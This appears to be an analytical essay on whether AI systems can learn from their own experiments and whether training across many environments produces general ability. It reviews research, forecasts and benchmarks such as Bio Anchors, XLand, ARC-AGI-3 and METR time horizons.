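GLIDE learns from trials, but a person steers all the attempts that the robot imitates. In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues came closer to building a robot that improves through its own trials. Their robots started from human demonstrations and then practised tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer, earning a reward for success. A person could take over briefly to correct them. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often and worked 1.8 times as fast as robots trained by imitation.

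If each attempt takes ten seconds, a robot can make at most 900 attempts in 2.5 hours. Demonstrations and corrections help make up for this slow pace by keeping the robot from spending most of its practice time on hopeless movements.

### Learning from users

Deployed software can get quick feedback from the real world because its users supply it. The coding company Cursor reported in September 2025 that it was using RL to improve Tab, a model that suggests edits while programmers type. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect users' responses to it within two hours.

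In Cursor's simplified explanation, the model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

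This shows that a language model can improve from its own deployment, though the task was narrow. Acceptance is also an early signal. A programmer may accept code with a fault that appears only months later, and feedback on whether the code stays reliable would reach a model no sooner than it reaches people.

### Learning without forgetting

Cursor collected responses in batches and released retrained versions, whereas in continual learning a model keeps updating its parameters during use, so what it learns one day improves its work the next. In its protein experiments, GPT-5 instead received the results as files to read. Such files can guide a model without changing its parameters, but someone or something has to supply the right ones each time.

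Updating a model's parameters tends to erase older knowledge. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, a = 6 and b = 4, and its answer to an old task is a + b, which should equal 10. A new task requires a = 8. Training on the new task alone raises a to 8 and leaves b at 4, so the answer to the old task becomes 12. Setting b to 2 would satisfy both tasks, but the new training data provides no signal to change b. Large models have the same problem across billions of shared parameters.

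Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces forgetting, but it takes more computation as the old examples accumulate. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model a large memory and updated only the parts it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. Learning the new facts this way lowered the model's score on a test of older knowledge by 11%. Ordinary training that taught it the new facts equally well lowered the score by 89%, and a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters lowered it by 71%.

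This is a large improvement, but if every update caused an 11% loss, ten updates would leave the score at 31% of its original level. Remembering separate facts is also easier than learning a trade over several years. RL may help with skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that RL causes less forgetting than training on supplied answers when both methods reach the same skill on the new task. In RL, a model learns from attempts it was already fairly likely to make, so its behavior changes less.

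### The enzyme system in the DNA databases

A learner may not need new experiments if people have already recorded the evidence and missed what it means. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims a discovery of this kind. The company told its Claude agents to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), roughly 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in about 21 hours and picked out 20 promising systems.

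One agent noticed a series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic said earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize key features of the wider system. The company named the system ART. Its human scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

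Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he found them in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He says the group used the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says the AI found for itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

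Mestre calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't show that it did. He thinks his material may have reached the model through training, but thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations.

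The public evidence doesn't show how independent Claude's finding was. An outside investigator would need the agents' instructions and search records, details of the training data, and the dates and contents of Mestre's drafts. Either way, existing data contained a pattern that nobody had published. If Mestre's account of the dates is right, people had already found the pattern, so the case is better evidence that old data holds unnoticed conclusions than that an AI is needed to find them.

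### Whether experiments set the pace of discovery

OpenAI says the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, or repeated rounds of experiment. If so, even a superhuman reasoner would spend most of its time waiting for results. The history of medicine gives good reason to take this view seriously. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed those beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by giving some patients one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and others a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Better reasoning might have raised doubts about the drugs, but no one could have established from the existing records that they were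 killing people.

Physics offers an example on the other side. By 1859, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and some looked for an unseen planet to explain it. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the difference, about 43 arcseconds a century, without any new observation of Mercury. The model in Patel's example, trained on the data of 1900, would have had the same evidence about Mercury. Physicists still needed new measurements to test the theory. It predicted that the sun would bend starlight twice as much as Newton's theory predicted, and in 1919 they measured the bending.

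A simple formula combines the two positions. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes to experiments, and k the fraction of those experiments that a better reasoner would still need. If the reasoner did everything else instantly, the project would be faster by a factor of

1 / (s × k)

How much superhuman reasoning can speed up science depends largely on how many experiments it can avoid. If experiments take 60% of a project's time and the reasoning becomes almost instant, the project is only 1.7 times as fast when it still needs every experiment, but 17 times as fast when it needs a tenth of them.

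The evidence on this is mixed. Before GPT-5 received the paper with the $698 recipe, it had suggested several of the recipe's critical ingredients, so it could use existing chemistry to anticipate some results. But it still needed thousands of trials to find a better mixture, and the Gemini system failed to foresee an incompatibility that spoiled most of its first 384 experiments. The savings are also limited in some fields. Even if a reasoner designed the right drug to prevent dementia on the first attempt, people would have to take it for years before anyone knew it worked.

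## Whether many environments produce general ability

A reasoner can skip an experiment in an unfamiliar field only if something it learned elsewhere applies there. This transfer also distinguishes general intelligence from a long list of skills. Developers can now produce thousands of training environments, but more environments help overcome the limit on generality only if training in them also improves a system's performance on tasks they don't contain.

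### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, described two possibilities. Under the easy paths hypothesis, training in many different environments would lead to general intelligence. Under the hard paths hypothesis, few environments would, even if they combined many complex tasks, so developers would have to discover which features of an environment lead to general intelligence.

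In the hard paths hypothesis, the paths are the routes that training takes through a model's possible parameter settings. These settings can be pictured as a landscape where lower ground means less error, and training moves downhill in small steps, following the local slope. The deepest valley might hold a generally intelligent model, but training can still end in a shallower one if the slopes near the start lead there. For example, a model learning addition from a fixed list of sums lowers its error a little with each sum it memorises, but learning half of a method for carrying digits may not lower its error at all. So the hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence would perform best in almost every environment.

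Ngo's main evidence was the history of game-playing programs. Researchers once thought that a program would need something like general intelligence to play chess well, and later had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. Each time, the resulting program matched or beat the best humans but could do nothing else. Ngo also argued that this pattern should be expected to continue, because training directly rewards performance only on the tasks in the training set, and nobody can include every kind of task that people want a general system to handle. Techniques such as weight decay discourage memorisation, but Ngo thought researchers knew little about whether they could produce the kind of generalisation that lets people do mathematics, which evolution never selected for.

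Each game had only one goal and one set of rules, though. They show that training on a single closed game isn't enough to produce general ability, but they are much weaker evidence about training on a large and varied collection.

In 2022 Ngo told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that generality could mean coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a few examples, or acting coherently over days or months. He thought the three were connected because a system with a narrow job can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but any of these demands would force it to make fuller use of limited knowledge.

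### What human evolution proves

Nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce general intelligence, yet it did. This proves that some environment can, but it is little evidence of how many can. Suppose that either one in ten planets with animal life produces general intelligence, or only one in a billion does. In both cases, anyone who asks how common it is lives on a planet where it happened. Observing that it happened on our planet is equally certain under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change their relative odds. Some philosophers reject this reasoning. They argue that there are more observers if intelligence is common, so a person's own existence is some evidence that it is.

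The details of human evolution might help more. The easy paths hypothesis would be more plausible if our ancestors' lives had contained nothing unusual, but Ngo listed many features that may have mattered, including large social groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If general intelligence needed most of these at once, designing an environment that produces it could be hard.

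Ngo then proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species has as many neurons as people do, without its brain being heavier or using more energy. Its body stays the same while its brain evolves for a hundred million years. He expected most species to become better at living as they already do, without reaching advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Solitary animals would gain little from language, and animals without hands would gain little from complicated tools. Others might soon hunt so well that more intelligence would not help them.

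Nobody can run this experiment, so it mainly makes an intuition explicit. Ngo also accepted that the selection problem affects it. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history, and even distant species might share whatever feature made the difference, such as competition for mates. Their success wouldn't show that an artificial environment without that feature would work.

AI developers have a large advantage over evolution because they can start a model from human text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that language had a chicken-and-egg problem when it evolved, since speaking and understanding speech are each useless without the other. A model trained on human text skips this stage. Ngo agreed, but thought other features would be harder to supply. Even the best video games fell far short of letting a player use any object as a tool. And to learn how to invent a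 scientific theory, a model might need thousands or millions of examples, many more than people have produced.

### Environment or architecture

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that environments weren't holding the field back. He argued that a lack of simulators hadn't caused any failures at Go, and that more Atari games wouldn't help agents that did badly at the hard ones. He also pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on less than one full pass through its text. Ngo answered that slow progress in existing environments doesn't show whether different ones would lead further. He asked what researchers would do if they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they wouldn't know what to train on, environments would be the next obstacle.

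Developers have since spent heavily on environments, which suggests that Ngo was right to expect a shortage. The spending doesn't show which hypothesis is true, because a company would buy environments whether it wanted to fill in skills one at a time or produce general ability.

Byrnes thought the main obstacle was architecture, meaning the design of the network and its learning algorithm. GPT-3 is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and he doubted that any transformer, however large, could reason. In a deliberately simplified version of his view, a better architecture trained on the same text as GPT-3 would become generally intelligent. Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, leaned toward the view that what a powerful learner learns depends mostly on what its training requires, so if predicting text doesn't require reasoning, a new architecture won't produce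 it. Shah added that larger transformers might still be able to reason.

DeepSeek-R1 solves hard mathematics problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and it is a transformer, which counts against the idea that reasoning needed a new architecture. Its training fits Ngo and Shah's view better, since DeepSeek added RL on problems with checkable answers to the text prediction used to train GPT-3. But later models also reasoned better than GPT-3 before any RL, so text prediction evidently required more reasoning than Ngo had feared.

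Shah said the hard paths hypothesis was one of the main reasons he expected general AI later than many colleagues did, but GPT-3's generality had already made him think that designing the environment might not be so hard. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence in that direction. GPT-3 was probably general because predicting text, unlike playing chess, involves many different tasks, such as translating, adding numbers and guessing why a character is angry. A model with limited capacity does better by learning skills that serve several of these tasks than by memorising each page.

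### Chollet and Yudkowsky on environment and culture

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a stronger claim in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until AI was soon far more intelligent than humans. Chollet thought this impossible because an individual's intelligence depends on its body, upbringing and culture as much as on its brain. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of a few thousand words and never learned to read. He concluded that "our environment, not our brain" now holds our intelligence back, and that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve about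 as much as a clever person.

He also argued that no intelligence is really general. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky answered both arguments in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.) He used coin tosses to show what generality can mean in practice. Suppose a coin may be biased, and that every degree of bias is equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of another head as

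(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. A rule that always predicts 73% does slightly better if the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, but much worse if the true figure is 7%. Laplace's rule is more general because it soon gets close to either figure. A person is more general still, because they notice when the coin keeps repeating a head followed by two tails and can then predict every toss, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads.

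The theorem averages over all possible sequences, most of which are noise that no method can predict. The real world has patterns, and some learners can find many more kinds of pattern than others. This refutes the claim that general intelligence is impossible in principle, but not Chollet's point about environments, because even the most general learning rule can't learn how a coin behaves without data from tossing it.

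Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. People learn Go from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all in three days without either. Humans also built civilisation without a finished culture to learn from. He saw no reason why a program couldn't overtake people at reasoning or scientific investigation in the same way.

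The Go example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the rules of Go give every finished game an immediate, exact result. Civilisation did teach itself, but it took thousands of years of trying things in the world, so its example doesn't show that an AI could do so quickly. His stronger argument is to ask why people are so much better at shaping the world than chimpanzees are, if the environment alone sets the limit. Chimpanzees raised in human homes get much of a child's environment, yet none has learned to hold a conversation. A better brain can therefore get much more from the same surroundings. This is consistent with Chollet's examples, which show that the same brain gets much less from poorer surroundings.

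### The cost of running evolution again

If nobody knows which features of an environment matter, developers could in principle copy the whole process that worked. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this idea as an extreme case in a 2020 forecast known as *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that would transform the world, and when developers could afford it. She based her six estimates, or anchors, on comparisons with biology, such as the size of the human brain.

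The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons appeared. Cotra took this period to be about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the typical animal was tiny, like a nematode worm, that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and that each one's neurons did the equivalent of 10,000 arithmetic operations a second:

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations

That is about 10^18 times the computation that went into GPT-3.

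The calculation leaves out the environment those animals lived in. Neurons respond to light, food and predators, so a simulation of evolution has to generate these as well. Cotra assumed that running the model would take far more computation than running its environment. This is clearly true for text, which takes almost no computation to supply. She was less sure about rich simulated worlds, but thought it likely there too. Game-playing agents and their games used roughly similar amounts of computation, and she expected the amount used by the agents to grow faster.

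Whether she was right depends on how detailed an environment evolution needed. The brains in her estimate use 10^25 operations a second, so an environment that used 4 × 10^24 would hardly change the total. That is about 8 × 10^11 operations a second for every 100 square metres of the Earth's surface, only a few per cent of what a good graphics card can do but enough to run a simple game such as Minecraft. Divided among 10^21 worms, however, it is 4,000 operations a second each, far too few to simulate the soil around a worm. Giving every worm 10^11 would raise the total to about 10^48, and one estimate for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule is 10^60.

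The anchor is also based on a run that succeeded. If only one in a thousand planets like ours produces general intelligence, developers would need about a thousand runs on average, or 10^44 operations, even if simulating the environments took no computation. So the anchor is a safe upper limit only if the easy paths hypothesis is at least partly true.

None of this changes Cotra's overall dates much, because she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. She put the chance that 10^41 operations or fewer would be enough at about 90%. But she assumed that suitable data and environments would be available, and acknowledged that the figure should be somewhat lower to allow for a shortage of them. Her forecast therefore largely left out the hard paths hypothesis, although Ngo used it as his baseline when he spoke to Filan.

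The forecast went wrong for another reason. Its median date was in the 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, attributes most of the error to underestimating how quickly researchers would find more efficient training methods. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Together with growth in computing power, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Putting the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model moves its date for human-level general AI from 2043 to 2030.

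The faster rate would also shorten the delay caused by an environment that takes more compute to run. Offsetting a millionfold increase in compute would take about 11 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about six at 10.7-fold. But more efficient learning helps only if the learner needs fewer steps in the simulation, because it doesn't reduce the compute needed to simulate weather or soil.

### Training on many games

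DeepMind tried a much cheaper way to produce general ability through varied training. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, coloured objects and other players, along with goals such as getting near a purple sphere. The training procedure selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents. Each agent in the last of five generations trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

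The agents then faced tasks they had never seen. They earned some reward on all but a few, and those were impossible even for a person. They could also play games that the researchers had designed by hand and kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. With 30 minutes of extra training, they could adapt to a difficult new task that agents trained from scratch didn't learn at all.

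*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested how fast an agent could learn new tasks. DeepMind enlarged XLand to more than 10^40 possible tasks and added hidden rules. For example, touching a black cube to a yellow pyramid might turn them into a new object that the agent needed. The agent, AdA, got several attempts at each task. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so any improvement came from its memory of earlier attempts. It worked out unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people did. Larger models, longer memories and a richer collection of training tasks all improved the results.

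AdA counts against the strict form of the hard paths hypothesis, because practice on enough tasks taught a network to experiment and remember the results without anyone programming it to. But every test took place in the same kind of room, with the same kinds of object and the same physics, so the tests showed generality only within XLand. The agent couldn't read text, so nobody could test whether its ability to experiment would help it repair a web server.

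Language models make wider tests possible, because one model can play a game and then sit a mathematics exam. *SPIRAL* (2025) had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters play Kuhn poker against itself. The game uses three cards. Each of two players puts in one chip, receives a card and can then bet one more. A player facing a bet pays one chip for the chance to win three, so calling is worth

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

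where p is the chance of holding the better card. Calling pays whenever p is above a quarter. Training on this game alone raised the model's mathematics scores by 8.6% and its scores on general reasoning tests by 8.4%, although it practised no mathematics problems. Imitating 25,000 games by expert players helped less. The researchers found that the model carried over habits such as weighing expected values and working through cases one at a time. Adding noughts and crosses and a negotiation game helped further, but a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well gained only 2%.

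### Whether mathematics and code help elsewhere

A model can improve on a new subject without transferring skills from the one it was trained on. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out skills the model already had. Llama models showed little or no benefit. SPIRAL used a different Qwen model, and some of that model's gain may have the same cause. The stronger model gained little, as one would expect if poker mostly brought out habits that a well-trained model already uses.

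*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 downloadable reasoning models. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks, such as answering science questions, planning or following instructions. The researchers then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, some with RL and some by imitating worked solutions. The copies trained with RL also improved in other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost general skills. Since the base model and the subject were the same, the training method explains much of the difference. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL causes less forgetting.

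The effect of RL also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) collected 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when RL covered other subjects. For logic puzzles, simulation and tables, they needed practice on the subject itself to improve by much. Human text contains a great deal about mathematics, code and science and much less about the other three. So RL on one subject seems to help with another mainly when pretraining has already covered it, and RL again appears to bring out existing ability more than create it.

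These results suggest that today's models more likely get their breadth from pretraining. They also give less reason to expect that RL in one area will produce skill in an area that human records barely cover. Zeng and colleagues found that varied training environments do help, but their test environments came from the same collection.

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first. He also suspects that companies design RL environments with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why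 models score well on tests but make basic mistakes in practical work.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the second student also has years of other experience and whatever evolution built in. But a model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of text and still needs far more practice. Sutskever also leads Safe Superintelligence, a company looking for methods that generalise better, so he has a stake in the claim that current ones don't.

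### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed a well-known test of generalisation, the ARC benchmark. The first version, from 2019, consisted of coloured-grid puzzles that people find easy and that programs couldn't solve by recalling facts. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive worlds. A player receives no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which describes the plans for this version, says its designers were building hundreds of new environments and would score systems on how efficiently they used their actions, which penalises systems that finish by trying everything.

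According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people reliably solved the environments within limits on time and actions, while AI systems struggled without a lot of outside help. Scores rose quickly after that.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | September | 99.9% |

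A harness is the program that connects a model to the test and manages what the model remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports both Astra results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and treats the first as the fair comparison with other models. The second harness used OpenAI's own method for managing the model's memory. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. Using such a harness is legitimate, since people also take notes when they explore something new, but a score measures the model and its harness together.

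The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months shows that the failures in March didn't reflect a lasting limit on this kind of learning. It also weakens Sutskever's comparison with people, at least for short games. The scores come from environments that the foundation doesn't publish, so the models can't simply have memorised the solutions.

Models may still have practised on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers had begun to aim training data at the earlier versions, which let models overfit to them despite the tests' careful design. A developer could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules, much as DeepMind did for AdA, and train a language model on them. If the model then did well on the foundation's games, it would have learned how to pick up new games of that type, a real ability that AdA had in a simpler form in 2023. That would be little evidence that the same model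 could learn how an unfamiliar company works.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something closer to Ngo's idea of acting coherently over long periods. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, lets a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks but only 20% of four-hour ones. A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of one-hour tasks, so it is still far from reliably replacing a person for an hour.

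*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. It also estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In March 2026, METR published a correction to its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

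METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warns that the present set of tasks can't reliably measure anything above that. Locating the midpoint of the fitted curve requires failures as well as successes, so when a model completes most of the longest tasks, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours. Building longer tasks is slow because METR has to pay people to spend days on each one.

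The tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where developers can most easily write graders and run RL, and they need an outcome that METR can score. A longer horizon shows that a model can keep more steps in order and recover from more of its mistakes, but not that it could manage a building site for a week, or even that it learned to persist from tasks unlike those in the test.

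### Transfer or coverage

Neither measure shows how the models improved. A higher score could come from transfer, from practice on similar tasks, or from a better harness. Developers of the leading models don't publish their training tasks, so outsiders can't tell how closely a test resembles tasks the model has practised. Keeping a test secret helps prevent its answers from leaking, but developers can still train models on the same kind of problem.

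A developer could separate these explanations by sorting its RL environments into families, such as games, spreadsheets, laboratory planning and web browsing, then training one copy of a model on all of them and other copies that each leave out one family. If the copy trained without games learned unfamiliar games almost as well as the full model, the ability would have come from training other than games. If its score fell towards the pretrained model's, the full model's skill would depend on having practised games. Even a smaller version of this experiment would distinguish the explanations better than another record score would.

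Weak transfer would matter less for ordinary work if developers could build an environment for every occupation. One model could then outperform most individuals in law, accounting, programming and drug design, even if training in each field added little to its skill in the others. Ngo expected general intelligence to provide this breadth, but here it would come from training on each occupation. The model would still fail where no one has built an environment, which includes most problems that nobody has thought of yet.

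Relying on coverage also makes progress depend on whoever builds the environments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems don't need ever more data to improve AI software, because progress in software means getting the same ability from less data and computation. They do need better data, which developers now get partly by paying experts to record their work and by building RL environments. Once AI surpasses those experts, they may have little left to teach it. Forethought expects this to slow rapid progress but not prevent it. Weak transfer would lengthen the delay, because AI systems would have to build an environment for each new field before they could become good at it.
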